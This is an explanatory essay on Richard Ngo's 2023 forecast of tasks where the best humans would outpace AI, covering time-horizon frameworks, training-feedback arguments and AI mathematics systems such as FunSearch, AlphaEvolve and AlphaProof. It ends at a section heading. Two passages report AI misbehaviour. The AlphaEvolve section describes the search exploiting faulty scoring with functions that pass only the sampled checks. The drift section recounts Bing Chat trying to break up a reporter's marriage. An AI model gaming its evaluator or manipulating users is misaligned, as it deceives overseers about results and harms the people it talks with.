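# Where the best humans were expected to stay ahead of AI: new theorems, scientific breakthroughs, multi-day plans and manual work

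## The 2023 forecast and the terms needed to judge it

A neural network is a computer program that developers train rather than write line by line. They show it examples and adjust millions or billions of internal numbers until its output improves. ChatGPT and most of what people now call AI use neural networks. As these programs keep improving, researchers try to predict which kinds of human work they will match first and which they will match last. In May 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published one of the more specific predictions.

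*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) made predictions for the end of 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a hypothetical system that equals people at all or almost all mental work. Most of the predictions were about what AI would be able to do by then. Ngo expected neural networks to do better than most peer reviewers, design and distribute whole apps without help, write publishable books of 50,000 words, and beat any human at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes.

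The next list was shorter and covered tasks at which "the best humans will still be better (though much slower)". These were "generating scientific breakthroughs, including novel theorems", robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days, and doing typical manual labour, compared with a neural network controlling a robot. The list also included writing novels, which depends on literary taste and is a separate subject.

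Ngo gave a credence (a subjective probability) of more than 50% to his predictions about what networks would do. The list of human strengths comes afterward and has no figure of its own, so it seems fair to apply the same figure to it, but not a higher one. The figure also has to apply to each item separately, as one reader suggested in the comments, because a dozen claims that are each slightly more likely than not will almost never all come true. One wrong item is therefore weak evidence against Ngo as a forecaster.

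The forecast's date also includes a margin. Ngo wrote that his real expectations were mostly closer to two years than to the 2.75 he published, and that he added the extra time because other people would apply different standards. The added time makes it safer to predict that machines will manage something but riskier to predict that people will stay ahead.

The forecast also said that neural networks would have proved at least one new theorem by the deadline, so a single machine-made theorem doesn't count against it. It would be wrong only if machines had become better than leading mathematicians at producing new theorems by then. The surge of AI proofs came in 2026, after the deadline.

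### Tasks sorted by how long they take people

The predictions relied on Ngo's t-AGI framework for grading AI systems. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. The framework uses a scale rather than a single threshold, and Ngo gave examples for points along it.

| Time the expert has | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| One second | Trivia, naming the object in a picture, hearing whether a sentence is grammatical |
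| One minute | Questions about a short text or video, looking up a fact, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| One hour | Exams, short articles, medical diagnoses, legal opinions, the rules of an unfamiliar game |
| One day | Insightful essays, business negotiations, new apps, scientific experiments, reviews of papers |
| One month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing an operating system, making a new scientific discovery |
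| One year | Basically everything |

In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems had reached the one-second level, were close to one minute, and were a couple of years away from one hour. His deadline therefore fell at about the time he expected one-hour systems, and the items on the human list are well above that level. A plan that runs over several days belongs between the table's rows for a day and a month, and new scientific discoveries are in the row for a month. Hard theorems can take longer than any row in the table covers. Ngo's example of a project that takes people much longer than a year was the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, though he thought such projects can almost always be split into parts that a person can work on without keeping the whole project in mind.

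The framework's scale leaves out manual labour because it covers only cognitive tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines these as distinct from physical tasks. The prediction about robots was therefore separate, without support from the framework.

When a reader asked how long multi-day coherence would take, Ngo made a rough calculation. He counted a day as roughly 10,000 seconds, which is four factors of ten above one second, and guessed that AI would advance by one factor of ten every year and a half. That makes six years for a day and six or seven for several days, or about 2029 to 2030. He called the answer "very haphazard" and said that closer study might persuade him to double or halve the pace. Doubling it would move the estimate to 2026. His reasons for expecting a lag, chiefly that long tasks are harder to train for,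 matter more than the date.

The time limit in this framework applies only to the human. Ngo confirmed in the same discussion that the machine may take any amount of time. He also set aside how much computing power it uses, reasoning that a system able to do a task at all would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's supply.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, raised a harder problem in the comments. Edward Witten, the string theorist, can answer some questions about string theory in one second because he has spent decades on the subject, and Byrnes asked whether that makes them one-second tasks. Ngo replied that picking exactly the questions an expert has already studied is unfair to the machine, and that the fair task to consider is the month of study itself. Byrnes then compared two tasks that may each take a person a month, summarising a 10,000-page book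 and working out the design of a new kind of laser sensor. He expected AI to manage the first soon but thought language models would never manage the second, because the engineer has to build up a web of concepts that exists nowhere else.

Ngo granted that AI would not master all tasks of the same length at once, and held only that it would master them closer together than one would otherwise expect. This is a large concession, because it makes human time only a rough guide to difficulty, and AI could master two month-long tasks years apart. The idea still proved useful. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) credited Ngo with it and turned it into a measurement by timing skilled people.

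### The systems and the tests

Most of the systems in question start from a language model, a neural network that developers train on a very large amount of text so that it can continue, answer, translate or summarise text. On its own, it only takes in and produces text. It becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Definitions of an agent share this core but otherwise vary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how people evaluate such systems, concludes that the term has no widely accepted definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires that an agent make plans, adapt over several uncertain steps and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

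The harness is the software that supplies the loop and gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. All were open in August 2026, meaning nobody had published an answer. Its harness gives the model a command line, a text editor, algebra software, a to-do list, persistent memory, sub-agents to which it can hand parts of the work, and a readout of the time and money it has left. The model has no internet connection, so Epoch AI supplies 476,000 mathematics papers offline. The model writes an attempt at a proof, submits it to a checker, reads the errors and tries again, until the checker accepts a proof or the attempt reaches $300 or 72 hours.

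A score from such a test reflects both the model and the harness, so Epoch AI's official results exclude proofs it obtained with other configurations or bigger budgets.

The checker here is Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that verifies proofs written in its own formal language. Its kernel, a small core of code, tests every step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean is literal, unlike a statistical language model, and that several independently written versions of the kernel exist, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. But Lean can only certify the formal statement it is given. The question must first be translated into Lean's language, a step called formalisation, and the translation may not capture what the original asked. As SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of an earlier batch of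 AI proofs, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who chose the problems for the Erdős test, reviewed the 17 that Epoch AI's software had translated.

Automatic checking also matters in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This requires scoring an enormous number of attempts. When a program can compute the score, for example by running tests on code or checking a proof in Lean, researchers call it a verifiable reward. No program can compute a similar score for whether a research question was worth a year's work. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* says AI improved so fast at mathematics partly because answers are right or wrong, so a model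 can learn from its mistakes.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, like the 68 conjectures. Its scores mean little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The choice of people can change the conclusion. About five years ago OpenAI gave a set of school arithmetic problems to a model and to children aged nine to twelve. Mint reports that the children scored 60% and the model 55%, which delighted the researchers. They had also written that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem. The model had nearly matched the younger children but was still far behind that pupil.

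### "Best humans" and "ahead"

The same problem arises throughout this subject, where AI is compared with adults rather than children. A typical worker does the job for a living, while a typical expert also has training and some years of practice. Ngo's definition of a t-AGI compares AI with experts, but even experts vary widely. Kwa and colleagues found that skilled outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a body of software as the people who maintained it.

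The forecast sets a higher bar, the best humans, which most naturally means the leading people in each field. Ngo was explicit about the comparison when he predicted that AI would beat any human at writing plans, explaining that he meant any one human across many domains, not the best human in each. A system might write better business plans than any single consultant, averaged over all the firms that ever hired McKinsey, even if a great restaurateur could write a better plan for a restaurant. He also gave a rough sense of the gap between experts and the best humans. He expected that by the time systems beat most experts at 100-hour tasks, they would be far better than any human at one-hour tasks.

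For manual work, it hardly matters yet that the forecast compares robots with the best humans, because a robot that loses to an ordinary warehouse worker also loses to the best one. A robot that beat the ordinary worker would not disprove the forecast, since it could still lose to the best.

AI can also be compared with a whole field instead of an individual. Ngo extended his notation to cover this by defining a (*t*, *n*)-AGI as one that beats any group of *n* people who work together for time *t*. Open problems are an unusual test of this kind. A machine that solves one has done what no mathematician had managed to publish, though perhaps few had tried. A failure doesn't show that the machine is worse than mathematicians, since none of them had published a solution either. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) relies on this kind of evidence to call frontier AI systems superhuman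 at finding solutions to open mathematical problems.

Suppose a system proves one famous theorem and fails on 60 other open problems. It has beaten the entire field on the famous one. Leading mathematicians have not solved the other 60 either, so its success rate of 1 in 61 does not show that it is behind them. Testing whether it is ahead of them at "generating" theorems, in Ngo's word, would require giving both sides the same problems and counting how many each solves.

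The real figures are fairly close to this. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. In October 2026 OpenAI released results from a stronger internal model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63% of the 372. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) noted that the company had not released data on which problems the model failed to solve.

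How much a low success rate matters depends on the work. A theorem needs only one good proof, and failed attempts do no harm once Lean has accepted it. But a week-long plan can fail on its third day, and a robot that drops one plate in ten is no use in a kitchen. These tasks have to be judged by reliability, meaning success on every attempt rather than at least one. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model could complete fell by a factor of four to six when they raised the required success rate from 50% to 80%.

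The claims also differ on cost. Ngo's framework counts a result however much the machine's work cost. An employer or a university would want to know whether the machine can do the job for what a person costs, including the cost of failed attempts. If GPT-6 Astra had used its full $300 on each of the 68 conjectures, its two proofs would have cost about $10,000 each. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each of OpenAI's October results cost $100 to $1,000, but that covers only the successes. If each failed attempt cost as much, the cost per result is about eleven times higher, which is still small compared with the salary of a mathematician who spends a year on one problem.

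Finally, "ahead" compares a machine with people, but some of the most famous results come from people and machines working together. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers unsolved since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he found it while working with Claude, Anthropic's model, and that independent mathematicians confirmed all 17 million lines of it with several Lean checkers. Those checks show that the proof is correct, but not how much of it either Alpöge or Claude would have found alone.

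## Why training was expected to fall short on these tasks

Ngo's doubts about long plans and breakthroughs rested mostly on how developers train neural networks. Training needs an enormous number of scored attempts, and developers can collect far fewer when a task takes days or nobody can tell quickly whether the result is good. Ngo gave several versions of this argument in 2023 and other researchers have added to it, though some versions have held up much better than others.

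### Long tasks give little feedback

Suppose a company trains an agent in 10,000 copies of a simulated office that run side by side for 30 days. Researchers call each copy an environment and each attempt at the task an episode. If an episode lasts one minute, each environment completes 43,200 of them, and the company gets 432 million scored attempts. If an episode lasts three days, each environment completes ten, and the company gets 100,000. It has paid for the same computers for the same month but has 4,320 times fewer scores to use for training.

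Each score also carries little information. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an August 2025 blog post from Second Thoughts, puts it at roughly one bit per attempt, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A pass-or-fail score gives a full bit only when both results are equally likely, and otherwise gives less. If the model succeeds at a three-day task once in 100 tries, the average attempt yields about 0.08 bits, because failure was already very likely. A failing score also doesn't show which of several thousand actions caused the failure.

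This count assumes that the model works at a human pace. A model that worked 100 times faster would finish a three-day job in 43 minutes, and the company would get 10 million episodes in its month. But only the part of the job done inside a computer would speed up. Cells would still need the same time to grow and customers to reply, so the shortage is worst for tasks that involve waiting for the outside world.

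People need far less practice than AI. Second Thoughts points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars had logged millions of hours and were still working towards driving on motorways and in snow. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* suggests that people learn more from each example and inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, during which animals pursued long tasks such as finding mates. Developers can't make up the difference just by adding more practice, because playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours, and that many games don't exist.

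The arithmetic is hard to dispute. It matters less if a model can learn most of a long task from something shorter.

### The cost in computing power

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, turned a similar worry into a formula. TAI is transformative AI, which in this report means roughly AI that could speed up economic growth tenfold. Cotra estimated the computing needed to train it as

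Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The terms are:

- F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the amount of work that corresponds to a second of human thought or reading.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds.
- P is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- K and α are constants that describe how much more data a bigger model needs. Cotra's worked example uses 1,700 and 0.8.

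The last part, K × P^α, is the number of samples the model needs, and H is the length of each sample. Cotra defined H as the amount of data the model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. This can differ from how long the job takes. A customer service call may last several minutes, but a model can learn most of what it needs from much shorter stretches, because the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said.

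Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds, and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 operations per subjective second. Training it would take about 2 × 10^25 operations, or $200 million at the price she used. Because the training cost is proportional to the horizon, H, the same model would cost about $3 million to train on one-minute tasks and more than $30 billion on tasks of one working month, about 167 hours.

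Cotra's central estimates for training a transformative model ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on the horizon, H. She thought H could plausibly be anything from one second to several years and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She argued that H might be long because such a model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably selected for that ability over generations that lasted months or years, so training might need to judge each version of a model over a similar period.

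Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that training models for longer tasks probably wouldn't need much more computing. He thought people who expected otherwise were thinking about reinforcement learning in the wrong way and underestimating how much models had already learned on their own.

The evidence since then is thin. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* describes the empirical evidence as inconclusive and the theoretical evidence as weakly positive, and adds that H is very hard to measure for a real task. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that OpenAI's total research computing and the length of task its models could complete grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. Cotra's formula predicts this if everything except H stays fixed, but models also grew and algorithms improved over those years. The computing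 figures also involve guesses about which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra also underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Even if training on long tasks takes as much compute as her formula implies, companies could afford it sooner than she expected.

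### Drift from the training data

Ngo also argued that the longer an episode lasts, the further a model gets from anything it saw in training. A language model chooses each word based on the text before it. At the start of a job, that text is mostly an instruction from a person, and the model has seen millions of similar ones. After several thousand steps, it is mostly the model's own notes, error messages and half-finished work. If training never covered anything like this, the model's behaviour becomes harder to predict, and anything odd it writes becomes part of the text it reads next. This loop causes some of the mistakes that accumulate over a long plan.

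Second Thoughts gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot built on an early version of GPT-4, which tried to break up New York Times reporter Kevin Roose's marriage. According to the blog, the companies had apparently tested only short, functional exchanges, while Roose kept the conversation going for much longer. In a milder example from the AI Futures Project, Claude spent hours in Pokémon levels that a person finishes in minutes, often losing track of where it was or repeating what it had already done.

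But drift depends on the training, so developers can reduce it by training on longer episodes. They have also improved harnesses so that a model can take notes and reread a short summary instead of its whole history. Second Thoughts noted that by August 2025, the length of software task that models could complete had grown from about three seconds to about two hours in a little over five years. If drift imposed a fixed limit on task length, that limit was well above what models could complete in 2020.

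A harder version of the problem is that a model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so everything it learns on a project has to fit into the text it can reread. Second Thoughts compares this to an employee who is always in the first hour of a new job, and expresses doubt that rereading can replace learning on large projects. That doubt seems right for projects where the main difficulty is getting to know a particular company or laboratory, but fixed parameters seem less of a problem for a self-contained mathematical question.

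### Work that nobody can score quickly

In April 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, asked why language models weren't making discoveries. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that nobody had trained them to. He added that building a training environment for new scientific discoveries would be "really gnarly". Patel answered that this might be a reason to expect slower progress.

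Cotra suggested that when no program can score a long task, people could score its early steps, much as adults praise children for doing homework that will help them years later. This works if the people scoring know which early steps lead to success, but in research even experts often don't. Two good scientists can disagree about whether a project is promising. A model trained on their ratings would learn what sounds promising to scientists, which is somewhat useful but isn't the same as learning which projects succeed.

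*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written in early 2025, described a slow path for AI on which this problem never goes away. On that path, models keep getting better at self-contained questions with clear answers, and people get good at finding such questions in their work and handing them over. People still have to do the rest of the work, which limits how much time they save. The post suggested that one sign of a faster path would be developers extending the same training methods to tasks without clear right and wrong answers.

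The items on Ngo's list differ greatly in how easily their results can be checked. He listed "novel theorems" under scientific breakthroughs, but for training purposes a theorem is more like code than like a new drug, because Lean can check a proof.

### The novelty objection

Another common argument is that more practice wouldn't help because a language model learns by predicting text that people have written, so perhaps it can only recombine what people already know. That limit alone wouldn't rule out discovery. Much discovery is recombination, and a mathematical proof consists entirely of known rules applied to axioms and earlier results. It is harder to explain why models seemed so bad at recombining.

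Patel told Amodei in 2023 that the models had memorised almost everything people had written but hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would surely have combined two separate facts to find a cure. In 2025 he gave the example of a person who noticed that magnesium deficiency has effects in the brain similar to those of a migraine, and proposed magnesium as a treatment.

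*LLM Daydreaming* argues that even rare insights should have turned up somewhere, since tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously since late 2022. Its explanation, which strengthens the objection, is that a released model doesn't keep learning or thinking in the background. People do both, and can make a useful connection long after they have moved on to something else. The essay compares the model to a person who can't form new memories, and reports no known case of such a person producing a major new idea.

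AI companies build practice versions of common websites and pay experts to write out their reasoning. In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis compared this with Cyc, an earlier project that spent $200 million to enter 30 million facts and rules by hand in the hope that general intelligence would emerge. On this view, a model imitates intelligence well only where it has many examples to learn from.

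People have offered quite different replies:

- Perhaps nobody asked. The economist Tyler Cowen said so in 2023, but by Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) he was less sure, and reported that Patel had received no good answers.
- Perhaps people can't do it either. The blogger Scott Alexander told Patel that English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps" and rarely notice that they share a root. Patel countered with the scholar David Anthony, who used shared words for "wheel" and "horse" to infer a common ancestral people long before genetic evidence supported him. Alexander thought Anthony had needed years of work and good instincts about where to look.
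- Perhaps the models knew enough but weren't skilled enough. This was Amodei's guess in 2023, when he thought they were close to being able to put their knowledge together.
- Perhaps the search is too expensive. *LLM Daydreaming* proposes a program that picks two ideas at random, asks a model for a connection and asks a second model whether the result is interesting. Nearly all pairs are useless, and a million ideas make 500 billion pairs. The essay guesses that such background search might cost up to 20 times as much as the ordinary work.

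The replies about skill and search have held up best. Judging an idea is often easier than having it, and where judging takes very little effort, as in mathematics, a model can try a great many bad ideas to find a good one. In 2025 it was still reasonable to ask whether language models had produced any original insights. Abram Demski asked this in response to Cole Wyeth's claim that they couldn't do novel research, and his best example was a rumour about a chemistry problem. The AI proofs of 2026 settled the question for mathematics, since nobody had published those proofs for a model to copy.

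They don't fully answer Patel. The magnesium idea became a discovery because magnesium turned out to help patients, and if a model suggests 1,000 such ideas, somebody still has to test them.

### Why the reasons proved weaker in some areas

In practice, a model comes to a long task with skills from an enormous number of shorter ones, but most of these arguments assume that it learns the long task by doing it. Cotra saw in 2020 that skills from shorter tasks might carry over to longer ones. She expected that a large enough model trained on sums of increasing length would eventually learn the rules of arithmetic and then handle sums far longer than any in its training.

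She also gave a toy example of a long-horizon task that can be learned mostly through short practice. An AI has to learn to move a complicated body and then walk left for 10,000 steps, which is the only way to earn a reward. Learning to move is difficult but gives quick feedback, while learning to keep going left is very simple despite its horizon of 10,000 steps. If the task contains N units of short learning and M units of long learning, the average horizon is roughly (N + 10,000M) / (N + M) steps, or about 11 steps with 999 short units for every long one. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota was similar. A match takes about 20 minutes, but the system became strong with a training horizon of about two minutes because its fast, precise fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

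The AI Futures Project expects each extension in project length to require fewer new skills than the last, since an agent that can plan, organise and learn can apply those skills to a project of any length. Second Thoughts disagrees and argues that longer projects keep requiring new kinds of judgement. For example, spending two weeks building prototypes might make sense at the start of a two-month project but would be foolish in a one-month project.

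Developers can also divide a long project into short ones. The AI Futures Project describes Mark Zuckerberg building Facebook one stage at a time, with only a vague idea of where it would lead. Second Thoughts replies that the pieces of a real project aren't independent. A programmer who finishes one part of a system also understands the rest a little better, and 20 small realisations may lead to a new design. If a separate agent does each part and then forgets it, no agent has the realisations that might lead to that design.

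This is less of a problem in mathematics than in most work. Once the proof checker Lean has accepted an intermediate result, anyone can use it without knowing the proof. Software tests offer a weaker version of this benefit, because they catch many errors but don't show whether the code will be easy to change later. In both fields a machine can check the parts of a project as well as the whole, so the model gets feedback long before the project ends.

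### What this predicts

Together, these points suggest that AI's lag on a task should depend more on how expensive and slow the feedback is than on how hard people find the task. If a model succeeds with probability p and each scored attempt costs c, a successful example costs c/p on average, so difficulty raises that average by lowering p, and slow feedback raises it by increasing c.

Suppose a model solves a hard mathematical problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt costs $1 to run and check. A success then costs $1,000 on average. Suppose the same model designs a good laboratory experiment half the time, but each experiment costs $10,000 and takes a month. A success then costs $20,000 on average and takes at least a month to confirm. The mathematics is far harder for the model, but it is still 20 times cheaper to learn from. Difficulty still matters, because cheap attempts don't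 help if the model never succeeds.

For Ngo's list, this would put machine-checkable theorems first, then multi-day computer work that has good tests along the way. Research directions and laboratory discoveries would come much later. Manual work would also come late, although most adults find it easy. The reasons for this are different, and include the shortage of robot data and Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills which come naturally to people are often hard for machines.

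The prediction also depends on skills not transferring too well between fields. If a model could learn good judgement from proofs and code and then use it in biology, slow feedback in biology would hardly matter. In 2023 Amodei expected something like this, with all areas improving together, though not quite evenly. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* was gloomier, judging that o1 and o3, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, were mostly no better than their predecessors on problems without clear answers. That was an impression of models that are now old, and Second Thoughts still treated the question of transfer as open later in 2025.

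METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) provides a rough test of this prediction. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, collected public records of discoveries up to August 2026 and looked for changes in pace. The sharpest change was in software flaws. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August. Mathematics also seemed to have sped up, though METR found this harder to measure. Both results fit the prediction. In software, for example, a program can often confirm a flaw by triggering it.

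Optimisation doesn't fit the explanation that training falls short where feedback is hard to get. METR followed seven long-running efforts to make something faster or more efficient, and none showed a clear acceleration. They include Stockfish, a chess program whose strength anyone can measure by having it play thousands of games, and a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Feedback on such work is about as easy to get as it can be. METR found the result puzzling, because a research team had reported in January 2026 that AI improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems it tried.

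Feedback that is easy to get may be necessary for fast progress but not enough to produce it. METR suggests other possible causes. People have spent heavily on using AI to find software flaws, and AI companies may be keeping their own efficiency gains secret. AI agents also collected and analyzed the data for these records, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

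## How AI systems find and check new proofs

AI systems produce new mathematics in four main ways, and many projects combine them.

| Method | What goes in | What earns a good score | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search over programs | A scoring program and a simple first attempt | Building a better object than earlier programs did | A new example, such as a larger set | It can't show that no better example exists |
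| Reinforcement learning with Lean | A statement in Lean | A proof that Lean accepts | A formal proof | It depends on what Lean's library already covers |
| Agents that write and criticise | A question in ordinary language | Approval from AI reviewers | A written argument | Reviewers miss errors |
| Formalisation of a finished proof | A written argument | A translation that Lean accepts | A formal proof | The formal statement may differ from the original |

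### Evolutionary search over programs

Some mathematical problems involve finding the largest or most efficient object of a certain kind. Such objects can be very hard to find but easy to check. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, looks for them by having a language model write programs that build them. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to the cap set problem and others in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

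A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line. Each point is a string of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and three points are in a line if their digits in every position are either all the same or all different. For example, 0011, 0112 and 0210 are in a line. When each string is eight digits long, there are 6,561 points, and the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496 of them. There are around 3^1600 possible sets, far too many to check one by one.

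The researchers wrote a short program that gives each point a priority, goes through the points from highest priority to lowest, and keeps each one unless it would complete a line. A second program checks the finished set and counts its points. FunSearch changes only the function that assigns the priorities.

At first that function gives every point the same priority. If the program then takes the points in numerical order, it keeps exactly the 256 points that contain no 2s. FunSearch improves on this by repeating a loop:

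1. It picks two functions from a database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the weaker one first.
2. The language model writes a new function to continue the series.
3. The program builds a cap set with the new function and counts the points.
4. If the function runs properly, it goes into the database with its score.

The database holds several separate populations of functions, and FunSearch regularly replaces the weaker half of these populations with copies of good functions from the rest. This helps keep the search from spending all its time on small variations of one idea. The language model never changes. After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch had found a function that builds a cap set of 512 points.

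Because the result was a short program and not just a list of 512 points, the researchers could simplify it by hand, and they found that the set resembled a famous cap set in six dimensions. But the search only checks particular sets, so it doesn't show that 512 is the maximum. Proving that would require an argument that covers every possible set of 513 points.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which can rewrite hundreds of lines of code instead of one short function. It needs thousands of samples instead of millions because it uses stronger models. The system often evolves a search method rather than the object it is looking for. Each new program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. One slow, compute-heavy call to a language model can then start a low-compute search through millions of candidates.

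AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The textbook method uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve's method uses 48 and works for complex numbers. Its programs searched with approximate decimals, so the evaluator rounded every entry to a whole or half number before checking the method, which made the result exact.

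Saving one multiplication matters because a computer can split a large matrix into blocks and use the same method at every level. Matrices with 1,024 rows and columns have five levels, so the number of multiplications falls from 49^5 to 48^5, or by about 10%. The speed also depends on the number of additions.

In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic later transformed AlphaEvolve's method so that it no longer needs complex numbers. They also note that another group had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations.

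In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures as well as the successes. It matched the best known result on most problems, beat it on several and fell short on others. It worked best when small changes to a program produced small changes in the score, which let the search improve step by step.

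AlphaEvolve also exploited faulty scoring. For example, if a problem requires a function that is positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks it at only 1,000 points, the search may find a function that is positive at those points and negative between them. That function would get a high score without solving the problem.

Expert advice made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results. In one test the researchers asked for the smallest set of a certain kind, and AlphaEvolve's sets were much larger than the best known ones. When they told it what size was possible, it soon found sets close to that size. Nobody can give this hint for an open problem, so AlphaEvolve's success at rediscovering known results may overstate how well it would do on new ones. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that it is good at finding things within reach of current mathematics that nobody had taken the time to find,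 and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

Researchers were still extending AlphaEvolve's method in 2026. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite a program that takes about five hours to produce each result, then checked the final answer with exact fractions. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) evolved the guidance given to a coding agent. Other systems retrain the language model on the target problem during the search, an approach that *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts with AlphaEvolve's. It isn't clear how much the evolutionary search contributes, since *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) argues that simpler methods can compete with it.

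### Reinforcement learning with Lean

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, searches for proofs instead of objects, so it can prove that a statement holds for every number or that no object of a certain kind exists. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

The system first needed a large supply of problems written in Lean. According to Nature Asia (2025), it produced 80 million formal statements automatically. DAIR.AI Academy's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* adds that they came from about a million problems in ordinary language, and that the translator succeeded on its first attempt 60% of the time. Translation errors do less harm in training than they would in an exam, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement,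 and trying to prove or disprove it is useful practice.

AlphaProof then learned to prove these statements one step at a time. At each point, Lean shows what remains to be proved, and a neural network suggests possible next steps. For example, to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², it might suggest induction. Lean would then split this goal into two smaller ones: show that the claim holds for zero, and that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. If a suggested step is invalid, Lean rejects it immediately.

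The network also estimates which partial proofs look promising, and the system explores those first, much as a chess program looks further ahead after good moves than after bad ones. The design comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Once Lean has accepted a complete proof, the system trains the network on its steps. The improved network can then prove harder statements, and those proofs become new training examples.

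This process fails when a problem is so hard that no attempt succeeds, because there is nothing to learn from. For such problems, AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem, trains on them and then returns to the original. Some variants are easy enough to solve, and the methods that work on them may also help with the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. The students had nine hours, while the AI systems needed several days of computing, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). Olympiad problems have known solutions and use fairly elementary ideas. Research often involves concepts that a prover can't use until somebody defines them in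 Lean.

By 2026 a general language model could replace a specialised prover, as in the Erdős test described earlier. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes an agent for this kind of formal work in mathematical research.

### Agents that write and criticise

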